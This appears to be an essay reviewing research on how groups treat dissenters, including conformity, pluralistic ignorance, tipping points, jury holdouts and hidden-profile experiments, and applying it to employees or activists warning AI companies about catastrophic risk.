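William Crano's leniency contract describes how groups treat dissenting members they want to keep. Under this unspoken bargain, members listen politely, don't argue very hard and don't insult the speaker, but everyone understands that they won't change their minds. Alvaro and Crano argue that this courtesy carries a hidden risk for the majority. They follow a view associated with the philosopher Spinoza, that people first accept what they hear and need extra effort to reject it. If members don't make that effort, the message can affect their attitudes on related issues. If those attitudes change enough, they may unsettle the original one, which then shifts later.

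In a 1997 study by Alvaro and Crano, students at a university where progressive views were the norm read a message against allowing gay people to serve in the military. It did not change their views on that subject. But when the message came from a minority of fellow students, they became less favourable to gun control, which it had not mentioned. This effect was smaller when the message came from a minority outside the group. Earlier tests had shown that students' attitudes to the two issues were linked, although the students saw no connection.

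The result fits the leniency contract, but a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on Spinoza's ideas is also possible. Students who were unwilling to side openly with the message may have accommodated the speakers, who were their peers, by making a small concession on an issue where it was less noticeable.

The contract also limits members' leniency to dissenters who don't challenge the group's existence or central beliefs, which matters a great deal for AI warnings. It covers an engineer who says that a safety test is badly designed, but probably not one who says that the company's main product could kill everyone and that the company should stop making it.

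People can also become less receptive to a minority view when the issue affects them personally. *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1992 experiment by Trost, Maass and Kenrick in which students read arguments for making every graduating student sit a comprehensive final exam. The arguments were presented as the view of either a majority or a minority of students on campus. When the exams were nine years away, the minority's arguments were more persuasive than the majority's, and readers wrote down mostly favourable thoughts. When the exams were a year away and would affect the readers, the minority's arguments drew mostly unfavourable thoughts and did not change opinions on average.

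Both minority messages made people think harder, but only one persuaded them. AI engineers resemble the students who would face the exam the next year, because they could soon lose their income or their life's work if they accept a warning. Most other people lose little by accepting it, at least at first.

Most of this evidence comes from people who read a message alone. Prislin points out that in groups that must discuss an issue and decide on it together, minorities have often changed what others openly say about the issue itself. A dissenting colleague in a meeting may therefore have more direct influence than the leniency experiments suggest.

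### From argument to exclusion

Stanley Schachter's 1951 experiment is the classic study of how groups reject a dissenter. Students joined one of four kinds of club. The case-study and film clubs were cohesive because their members were interested in the topic, unlike those of the editorial and radio clubs. At the first meeting, eight to ten people spent 45 minutes discussing what to do with a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. The task was relevant to the case-study and editorial clubs but not to the film and radio clubs.

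Three of the people in each club were confederates. One argued throughout for the position the others most opposed, usually a long jail sentence. Another started with that view and gradually adopted the group's, and the third agreed with the group all along. Afterwards, members said how much they wanted one another to stay in the club and nominated people for committees.

According to *Conformity and Deviance*, members least wanted the person who kept disagreeing, especially in the cohesive clubs. They also nominated that person for the low-status correspondence committee more often than expected by chance. The person who came round to the group's view did as well in the nominations as the one who had always agreed, so the groups evidently forgave disagreement once it ended.

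Schachter expected groups to argue with the deviant more and more, then give up. This well-known sequence of persuasion followed by exclusion appeared in only one of the four kinds of club, those that were both cohesive and working on a relevant task. In the other three, members talked to the deviant more and more until the end. The clubs with neither cohesion nor a relevant task talked to the deviant second most, which Schachter had not predicted.

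An early replication of Schachter's experiment compared cohesive and less cohesive groups of high school boys working on a relevant task. The boys rejected the deviant more in the cohesive groups (p < 0.01), but they did not stop talking to him. The difference in rejection had been weaker in Schachter's own data (p = 0.12).

The most recent attempt to replicate Schachter's results, by Wesselmann and colleagues (2014), had mixed results. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an atlas of replications, quotes their conclusions. They replicated the vote against the deviant with a smaller effect, but failed to replicate the committee result, and the pattern of talk showed only a trend in the direction Schachter had reported. It seems fairly safe to say that groups like a persistent dissenter less, but the evidence that they will stop talking to one is much weaker.

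Time pressure makes exclusion more likely. *Conformity and Deviance* describes later research in which groups first tried to persuade the dissenter, then asked them to go along so the group could finish, and often ended by ignoring them, which researchers call "symbolic exclusion". When the objections stop, the dissenter may think the group is coming round, when it has actually given up on persuading them.

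Outright expulsion is rarer. The sociologists Robert Dentler and Kai Erikson argued in 1959 that groups tend to keep their deviants because deviants are useful, for example in showing everyone the limits of acceptable behavior. But Butera and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Wolf in which consistent deviants had less influence in cohesive groups, especially when the group could easily get rid of them. An employee whose manager can move them to another project is similarly easy to get rid of.

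A group's reaction also depends on what the dissent appears to attack. Levine and Marques report that in Ditrich and Sassenberg's research, people wanted to exclude a deviant when they thought that person had undermined what the group was essentially about. This fits the limit on the leniency contract and suggests that a dissenter should connect the warning to something the group already stands for, such as an AI company's safety mission.

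### Critics from outside

People resent some criticism mainly because of who it comes from. In 2002 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues had Australians read criticism of Australians. The same remarks annoyed readers more when a foreigner made them than when another Australian did, and readers were more inclined to see the Australian's criticism as constructive. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

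Six experiments in France and the United States found practically no difference in how harshly people judged a deviant member of their own group and an outsider with the same opinion (d = −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06). That estimate is precise enough to rule out anything but a tiny effect in those settings. Earlier studies described by Levine and Marques had found a "black sheep effect", in which people judged the group member more negatively, presumably because the member reflected badly on the rest of them. Given the later results, the risk of harsher judgment is a weak reason for insiders to leave a warning to outsiders.

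Outsiders may have an advantage on questions that have a right answer. Alvaro and Crano suggest that people discount outsiders on matters of taste or opinion, where they expect to disagree with them. On factual questions, an outsider's view can serve as a check free of the group's biases. Outsiders should therefore stress the factual side of their case and keep the majority from treating it as a matter of taste. Warnings about AI are hard to classify. Whether a system will escape human control is a factual question, but nobody can look up the answer, so a sceptic can easily treat a forecast as a reflection of the forecaster's temperament.

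Listeners also respond to what they think the critic wants. In experiments summarised by Levine and Marques, Rios and Ingraffia found that people judged someone who exposed a group's misconduct more leniently when that person was called a "whistle-blower" rather than a "leaker", because they thought whistle-blowers cared more about morality and the good of the group. A company that calls a departing employee a leaker may therefore weaken the employee's warning without answering it.

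### People who do the right thing

A moral motive can also make a dissenter less welcome. In 2008 Benoît Monin and colleagues asked some students to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, with the evidence pointing to the only black man. These students, and others who had not done the task, then learned about a participant who had refused to do it because it seemed racist. Students who had completed the task liked the rebel less than someone who had gone along with it, while the others liked the rebel more.

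Both groups learned of the same refusal, but only one had reason to feel accused by it. According to Levine and Marques, O'Connor and Monin later looked for the cause of this dislike and found that people reacted to the rebel's refusal as well as to any spoken condemnation, and that the key was the reproach they imagined from the rebel. So a rebel who is careful not to criticise anyone can still cause resentment.

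Giving something up to make a warning credible can turn a dissenter's colleagues against them. An engineer who resigns over the risk of catastrophe gives outsiders some evidence of sincerity, but the engineers who stay may take the resignation to imply that they should have left too. That gives them a reason to find fault with the engineer who resigned, and a stronger one if they already have doubts about their work.

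The moral rebel experiments measured how much people liked the rebel, so we can't tell from them whether those people would also have rejected the rebel's argument.

### Disliking the messenger, accepting the message

In Schachter's design, members rated the deviant and also recorded their own opinions about Johnny Rocco, so rejection and persuasion can be examined separately. In the repetition with high school boys, members moved towards the deviant's position by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. The cohesive groups rejected him most. They also moved furthest towards his position, though that difference could be due to chance. Because every group contained a deviant, some of the movement may have come from discussing the case rather than from him. Still, the boys plainly did not have to like him to move towards his position.

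People are also poor judges of who has influenced them. In Russ's mock juries, male and female confederates had equal influence on the award, but participants of both sexes thought the women had been less influential. A researcher who had only asked participants how persuasive the dissenter was would have wrongly concluded that the women had less influence.

Fear of being seen with the dissenter can hide agreement. *Conformity and Deviance* describes a 1983 experiment by Maass and Clark in which people without firm views read summaries of discussions about gay rights, with four people on one side and one on the other. Readers who expected a group to learn their opinion moved towards the majority, while those who expected it to stay secret moved towards the lone dissenter. The 1994 meta-analysis found a much less clear split on average, so this result may not always recur. Most AI engineers,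 unlike the participants, also have a settled opinion to defend.

Over time, a majority can adopt an idea and forget the minority that started it, which Prislin describes as "social cryptomnesia". The dissenter may get no credit and remain unpopular long after the majority has accepted the idea.

An audience can also reject a message without disliking the messenger. The students who rejected the final exam were responding to an anonymous minority and a proposal that would leave them worse off, so they had no particular dissenter to dislike. They would still have faced the exam if the messenger had been more likeable.

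Dislike does the most damage when it cuts off the dissenter's access to the group. Macmillan Learning, citing the American senator Mitt Romney's break with his own party, argues that persistent dissenters may be disliked and ignored but can eventually make people rethink. That can only happen while the group still hears from them, and a group that stops inviting a dissenter to meetings will not hear the argument again, however consistent it is.

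### An engineer and an activist

Suppose two people tell an AI company's staff that the system they are building could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. One has worked there as an engineer for ten years, and the other is an activist who has never worked in the industry. None of the experiments above involved such a warning, so what follows about them is inference.

The engineer should get the better first hearing. Ten years of good work have earned the engineer credit with colleagues, who are likely to assume good intentions and, under the leniency contract, have a reason to be polite. Some may openly support a request for better testing. If the engineer asks the company to stop, colleagues may keep listening but support something milder, such as tighter limits on what the system can do unsupervised.

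But the engineer is also more likely to make colleagues feel accused. They can tell themselves that an activist doesn't understand the work, but that is harder to say of someone who helped do it. It might help if the engineer admits to having shared their view and says "we" when describing the mistake. The engineer should keep repeating the main claim and save any concession for late in the discussion, preferably on the remedy or the timetable. If the engineer resigned, some former colleagues would start to see an outsider, and the company would no longer face the embarrassment of ignoring a member of its own staff.

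The activist has not built up any credit with the staff, who may resent hearing an outsider make criticisms they already make among themselves. Moral condemnation would probably make this worse. The activist's best chance of persuading them is to talk about things they can check, such as a failed safety test or a prediction the company got wrong. Persuading one respected engineer to raise the same point might achieve more than giving another speech.

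The activist could address the public instead of the staff. Most of the public already shares some of the worry and may see the engineer as the outsider.

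## What does a dissenter do for people who already have private doubts?

A lone dissenter may get people to voice doubts they already have, even without changing anyone's mind. Suppose an engineer warns nine colleagues about catastrophe, and two of them already had the same worry but kept quiet because they thought nobody else did. Hearing the engineer may be enough to get them talking. They have learned nothing new about AI, but they now know that a colleague shares their worry. In experiments this effect is a good deal larger than the persuasion in the blue-green studies, but it only works on people who already have doubts.

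### Asch's line judgements

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) described what became the best-known experiments on conformity. Groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In each group, all but one of the students were confederates, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group went along with its mistakes in 36.8% of their answers, though about a quarter of them never did.

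When Asch interviewed the participants afterwards, some said they had decided that the group must be right. But many of those who gave the group's answer did so even though they suspected that the others were following the first speaker like "sheep" or had fallen for an optical illusion. Participants conformed less when Asch let them write their answers down instead of announcing them, so at least some of those who agreed aloud did not believe what they said.

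In another version, one other person in the group answered correctly throughout. Participants' mistakes fell to a quarter of their earlier rate, or about 9%. (*Rethinking conformity and imitation* gives an even lower figure, 5%.)

| What the participant faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Seven opponents | 37.1% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
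| A majority, with one ally who answered correctly | About 9% |

A single ally removed about three-quarters of the majority's effect, while increasing the number of opponents from three to fifteen made no real difference. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) excluded experiments with a divided majority from a meta-analysis because conformity can more or less disappear in them.

Asch's ally changed about 28 answers in every 100, while the two consistent confederates in the blue-green experiments changed about 8. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the ally had a much easier job. Asch's participants could already see which line was right, and only needed someone else to give that answer before they would give it themselves.

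### Does the effect still hold?

The conformity result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, with five confederates in each group and 202 usable participants. When the confederates were wrong, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. A second group, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, had an error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, with an average error rate of 25%.

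Franzen and Mader then asked the same participants about politics. When the confederates had all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, against 29% when the confederates had all said no. The average gap across five such questions was 38 percentage points. That gap is between groups pushed in opposite directions, so if both pushes had equal effects, each moved answers by about 19 points from what people would have said alone. Franzen and Mader add that the participants did not know the confederates and may have rarely thought about these questions. Engineers discussing the risks of their own product know each other and have thought about those risks a great deal.

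Their experiment had no ally, so the evidence that one ally frees people to disagree is still mostly old.

Asch's results are also easy to overstate. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises psychologists for presenting them as a story of conformity when roughly two-thirds of the answers were independent. Many people with doubts will voice them without any help, so a dissenter should not assume that a silent audience secretly agrees.

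### An ally with bad eyesight

An ally might help by providing evidence about the lines, or just by showing that disagreement is possible. To separate these effects, Asch used a dissenter who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong. When the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, participants' errors dropped to 9%, about the same as with a truthful ally. When the dissenter chose a line between the majority's answer and the right one, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate.

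In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine used a dissenter who wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines very well, according to Macmillan's psychology textbook. Participants still conformed less than they did without him, even though his answers can hardly have given them much information about the lines. The textbook gives no figures for how much less they conformed.

This suggests that a warning about AI risk can affect even colleagues who think the speaker has poor judgement. If one engineer says that catastrophe is practically certain, another may find it easier to admit to thinking the chance is 10%. But the second engineer, speaking straight after the first, may worry about being taken for the same kind of "doomer". Asch's participants didn't face this problem, because agreeing that a line is short doesn't give anyone a reputation.

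Asch also tested what happens when people lose an ally. With a partner who answered correctly for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 participants were completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, participants began to give in about as often as people who had never had an ally. In a variation, the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose again, but by less.

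A dissenter who resigns from an AI company may likewise damage colleagues' confidence less than one who stays and recants. The comparison is imperfect because leaving for an appointment with the dean involves no sacrifice, while a resignation over safety shows the remaining doubters what they might lose by speaking up.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Asch's participants knew that they disagreed with the group, but in a real organisation the apparent majority may not exist. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, many people privately doubt a view but each believes that the others hold it. Each goes along with it in public, and the others take that as evidence of sincere agreement.

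In a classic 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students how comfortable they were with campus drinking habits, and how comfortable the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of their surveys with 468 students in all, reports that students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. In the survey about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with their peers were less inclined to take action and felt more alienated.

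Misjudging what other people believe can have large consequences. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes research in Saudi Arabia by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. This kept some of their wives out of work. According to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), telling people what others think has produced rapid changes in behaviour, which suggests that they had not agreed with the norm all along. The paper also cites the economist Timur Kuran, who used the idea to explain how regimes that look stable can collapse suddenly.

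To find pluralistic ignorance among AI workers, a survey would have to ask them both what they believe about catastrophic risk and what they think their colleagues believe. No such survey appears to exist, either of AI workers or of the public. Some of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 may well have taken the risk seriously and expected ridicule from colleagues who also took it seriously, but their answers don't show what they thought their colleagues believed.

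It is also harder to believe in 2026 that nobody else in the industry is worried, because a senior colleague of Coxon's and many other employees of AI companies have publicly said they are. People could still misjudge how worried their own team is, since they see who speaks in meetings but have no anonymous survey of what their teammates think.

An anonymous poll would be an easy way to find out how many people have private doubts, but the result could disappoint the dissenter. If eight of ten engineers really think the danger is negligible, the poll will show the one silent doubter that the majority sincerely holds that view.

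### One speaker or a hundred

Even when everybody has doubts, the number who voice them can depend on a tiny detail. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed this with a crowd on the edge of a riot, and he intended the model for any choice whose downsides depend on how many others make it. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the downsides.

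Suppose 100 employees all privately doubt that their company's new system is safe, but each will speak up only after a certain number of others have. That number is 0 for the first employee, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, which prompts the second. Two people have now spoken, so the third joins them, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

If an employee with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1, the first employee still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching "a demented troublemaker".

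The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have spoken by time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first company, *F*(1%) is 2%, so one speaker leads to a second. In the other, *F*(1%) is 1%, and nothing more happens.

One more speaker would change that. If the dissenter persuades any one of the 99 to speak early, there will be enough speakers for both employees with a threshold of 2, and from then on there will always be enough to meet the next threshold. In Asch's experiments, too, adding one ally removed most of the conformity.

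Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make occasional errors, so that a few acted before reaching their threshold or held back after it. They drew groups of 100 from a population whose thresholds averaged 25. With exact thresholds, three-quarters of the cascades stalled. With a little randomness, all of them eventually reached everyone, because someone would act early and get the cascade moving again. Randomness helped much less in groups of ten, which have fewer people who might act early, so a small team can't count on chance to end a silence.

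Macy and Evtushenko also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 and nobody has a threshold of 0. Each member would speak as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first, so they all stay silent indefinitely. A lone dissenter would be enough to get everyone in this group to speak, but would have no way of recognising such a group in advance.

Granovetter's article illustrated the model but did not test it, and thresholds are hard to measure before people act. An employee also has to notice that others have spoken, which is less likely if they spoke in a different office. In a real company, some people with high thresholds would have no doubts and would join in only because staying silent had become awkward. A sudden wave of concern can therefore exaggerate how worried people are, just as the earlier silence understated it.

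### How large a minority does it take?

Thresholds vary from person to person. Researchers who study critical mass look for the share of a group that must be committed to a new convention before everyone else adopts it. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

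In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the other people were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most people switched. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

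A simple model accounts for this. Each person remembers the last dozen or so encounters and uses whichever name is likely to work best. Suppose you remember 12 encounters and switch once at least seven of those partners have used the new name. If 10% of the group are committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, this will happen by chance about once in 20,000 sets of 12 encounters. If 25% are committed, it will happen about once in 70. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, so a modest increase in the committed minority can tip the whole group.

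The often-quoted figure of 10% comes from a simulation by Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. The time needed for everyone to adopt the minority's opinion grew exponentially with population size when the minority made up less than about 10% of the population, but only logarithmically when it made up more. However, the uncommitted people in the simulation were very easy to convert. According to *Network resilience* (2020), they could keep an opinion through only one contrary encounter. Centola and colleagues found that their results did not agree with the 10% figure, and *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) could not confirm it with a different model.

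Centola and colleagues don't claim that 25% is universal either. The required minority is larger when people have longer memories, as *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) also found. It ranged from 10% to 40% in models reviewed in *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) when some people were more committed than others. It approached half the population under some assumptions in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026).

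In other simulations, much smaller minorities could prevail. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that activists who communicate a great deal could succeed with about a tenth of the people a random minority would need, although partisan divisions made this harder. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) simulated people meeting in groups instead of pairs. It found, surprisingly, that a very small minority could be enough if people were reluctant to change their views.

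Some conventions are also easier to overturn than others. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), AI agents played a similar naming game, and some names took a larger committed minority to dislodge than others. One population, with no committed minority at all, abandoned a name its members were biased against. These were language models, not people, but the result fits the idea that a norm few people privately like takes little pressure to change.

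So someone who warns about AI has no general percentage to aim for. If the 25% figure did apply, one person would be enough only in a group of four or fewer, and the team of ten would need three.

### Naming a face and judging a risk

There are good reasons to doubt that the naming-game result applies to beliefs about catastrophe. No name for a face was more correct than another, and participants wanted only to match their partners, so it made sense to switch once they expected to meet the new name more often than the old one. An engineer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% may treat three colleagues' estimate of 20% as evidence, but agreeing with them wouldn't make that estimate correct.

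Participants in the naming game also couldn't see that the new name came from a minority. They didn't know how many people were in their group and saw only what their current partner had typed, so someone who met several confederates could easily conclude that the new name was spreading. Colleagues in a meeting, however, know that they are hearing the same engineer for the fifth time. They can also dismiss the engineer as a crank, which participants couldn't do because everyone in the game was anonymous.

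People are often attached to their beliefs, whereas nobody in the experiment had much reason to be attached to the old name. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that such attachment can create extra resistance. When they added a bias towards the established convention to their model, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

A team's sense of which subjects are normal to discuss is much more like a convention. An engineer may seem eccentric for bringing up extinction when nobody else has, but perhaps not once several others have. If three engineers out of ten keep raising the risk of catastrophe, the team might start to put it on the agenda even though the other seven privately think it is as unlikely as they did before. Slowing down also resembles the naming game in one respect, because an AI company that slows down alone loses ground to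 its competitors but may not if they slow down too.

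## Does a dissenter change what a group decides after discussion?

A lone dissenter seldom gets a group to reverse its decision. But groups with a dissenter tend to discuss a question more thoroughly, and they sometimes decide better as a result, even if the dissenter is wrong. For example, an engineer who warns nine colleagues that a new system could cause a catastrophe might lose the vote on launching it but still make the launch safer, because the argument prompts someone to mention a failed test the others hadn't heard about.

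### One juror against eleven

The best evidence on whether a dissenter can win over a group comes from juries. Real juries rarely behave like the one in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror votes to acquit and slowly persuades the other eleven. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in the 1960s that when the first ballot produced a majority, the jury returned the majority's verdict in roughly nine cases out of ten, as Abramson (2007) recounts in *Anger at Angry Jurors*.

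In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans found similar results in 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. When a large majority of jurors (at least eight of twelve, for example) favoured conviction on the first vote, 89% of juries convicted, and when a large majority favoured acquittal, 87% acquitted.

The National Center for State Courts, in *Hung Juries*, was still "amazed at how often the plot from Twelve Angry Men plays out", because over 12% of the juries that began with a large majority for conviction ended up acquitting. Abramson gives the count as 11 trials out of 89. Only 3 juries out of 71 went the other way, from a strong majority for acquittal to a conviction. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since 89% convicting and 12% acquitting add up to more than 100%.)

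None of these counts isolates juries that began with one juror against eleven, as in the film. A jury split eight to four also has a large majority, but its four dissenters can support one another, so the success rate for a lone juror is presumably lower than 12%.

Jurors who can't persuade the majority may still be able to hang the jury, preventing a verdict. Juries hung in 6.2% of felony trials in a survey of thirty state courts that Abramson cites. In 19 of 42 hung juries for which researchers knew the final split, only one or two jurors were still holding out. But Kalven and Zeisel concluded that such jurors usually had allies when deliberations began. That fits Asch's finding that a single ally makes a majority much easier to resist.

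Most dissenting jurors go along with the majority. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". Between 38% and 54% of juries, depending on how one defines the jury's verdict, included at least one person who would have decided differently. Of 351 dissenting jurors, 82 hung the jury and the rest, about three-quarters, joined the majority. Some of those who joined may have been persuaded, since over 40% of them said they had changed their minds during deliberations. Jurors could also have taken the "one-person jury" question to mean their opinion before the discussion.

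Dissenters who favoured acquittal held out 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction, plausibly because jurors must acquit unless the prosecution has proved its case, so someone with doubts doesn't have to prove anything. An engineer might have a similar advantage in a company that launches a product only after its staff have shown it to be safe, but not in one that launches unless somebody proves danger. However, the advantage may only help dissenters hold out, rather than win others over. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* found no general bias towards leniency in 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Three-quarters of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first vote went on to convict.

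Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion that deliberation hardly matters is too strong, because many juries talk before they vote. Waters and Hans's jurors rated the timing of their first vote from 1 (right at the beginning) to 6 (the very end), and the average was about 3, so a dissenter could already have changed some votes before the first count. The majority can also prevail without social pressure, since strong evidence will convince most jurors before the first ballot and some of the rest later.

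But pressure also plays a part. Sundby studied interviews with jurors from death penalty cases and found that majorities won over holdouts in very similar ways. The majority first settled on a strong common position, then isolated the people who resisted it.

The engineer is in a weaker position than a lone dissenting juror, whom the other eleven often have to keep talking to. Most companies don't need a unanimous vote to launch a product, so the other nine engineers can move on to the next item.

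### Hidden profiles

Jury studies can't easily show whether dissent leads to better decisions, because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty. Psychologists avoid this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole has enough information to identify the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one.

For example, three engineers have to choose between two systems for monitoring an AI model. All three know of the same two strengths of monitor A, and each knows of one weakness that the others don't. All three know of the same weakness in monitor B, and each knows of one strength that the others don't.

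| Option | What each engineer knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Monitor B | 1 strength, 1 weakness | 3 strengths, 1 weakness |

If the strengths and weaknesses are equally important, each engineer will arrive at the meeting preferring A. If they voted immediately, they would unanimously choose the worse option. They will discover that B is better only if they share what they know.

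Groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985. In it, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was divided among them. Groups tend to compare preferences and settle on the popular choice before they have compared facts. When they do discuss facts, members mostly mention those that everyone already knows or that support their own preference.

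Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups, including when nobody starts out right. Groups of three students chose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's information sheet showed three good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

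The students studied their sheets and privately chose a candidate. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told each group that its members had partly different information, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that the decision had to be unanimous.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
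| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups with a dissenter talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for the groups that agreed. In one group that agreed from the start, nobody mentioned any information. The members told one another whom they preferred and chose that candidate.

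Groups of three with one dissenter succeeded 44% of the time, about as often as groups in which all three members disagreed with one another (43%). So a lone dissenter can be enough to start a proper discussion, at least in groups of three.

Surprisingly, the groups in the second row were nearly four times as likely to choose correctly as those that agreed, even though their dissenters were wrong. The finding is fairly fragile, because it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and earlier experiments give it little support. When Stasser and Titus created disagreement, 12% of the divided groups found the best option, against 24% of the groups that agreed. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, 5% of groups with one dissenter succeeded, compared with 0% of groups that agreed.

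The benefit of having someone who is right looks more secure, because the gap between the second and third rows is much larger. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign who preferred the best candidate. Students who picked the right pilot from misleading information may have been better judges, or better at arguing their case.

An AI company probably has plenty of hidden profiles. For example, one engineer might have seen a strange test result and another might know how often the monitoring fails, but neither has thought it worth mentioning. A colleague's warning about catastrophe gives both of them a reason to speak. But pooling facts only helps if someone in the group has relevant facts, and people have far fewer facts about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The warning is therefore more likely to improve a decision about the system the team is working on than to settle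 the question of extinction.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

If dissent improves decisions, a manager might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option, whatever the advocate personally believes. Charlan Nemeth, who used the ski-lift case to study when a dissenter should concede, has also studied whether a devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant learned that two other group members agreed with her that an injured person should get low compensation. In some groups, another member argued for high compensation. Participants either believed this was the dissenter's true opinion or knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were scripted and identical in both cases, so any difference had to come from what participants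 believed about the dissenter. Afterwards, participants wrote their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. The new experiment also measured the number and quality of people's solutions. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view participants didn't know, one they knew agreed with the assigned position, and one they knew disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

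It's strange that the second kind of advocate did worse. Participants knew that advocate believed the argument, so insincerity can't explain the difference. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously when they know somebody asked for it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that people can't really debate someone who is pretending, whereas someone who truly disagrees stimulates their thinking.

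Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates improve group decisions, though they add that some of the benefit may come from giving the discussion a structure. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's experiments also measured the ideas individuals came up with rather than group decisions.

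This suggests that if nobody on a team at an AI company believes AI poses a catastrophic risk, it is worth assigning someone to argue that it does. If somebody does believe it, the team should hear from that person. One likely advantage of assigning the role is that colleagues have less reason to resent someone for doing a job the manager gave them.

### Group polarisation

Discussion can also make a group more extreme by moving its average opinion further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarisation. If nine out of ten engineers think a system is safe, most of the arguments they raise will be reassuring, and each of them will hear some of these for the first time. People may also want to look at least as confident as their colleagues. A meeting about one engineer's warning could therefore leave the other nine less worried than before.

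The dissenter may still reduce this effect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite studies in which groups with internal disagreement polarised less, were less overconfident and were less likely to underestimate risks. The nine engineers would probably have reassured one another even more if the tenth had been absent.

Organisers of a deliberative poll design the event to prevent polarisation. They recruit a random sample of people, who are likely to start with a range of opinions, and give everyone balanced briefing materials. Moderators keep any one side from dominating the small-group discussions, and participants can question experts who disagree with each other. Participants answer the same questions privately before and after the discussions, and they don't have to agree on a joint decision.

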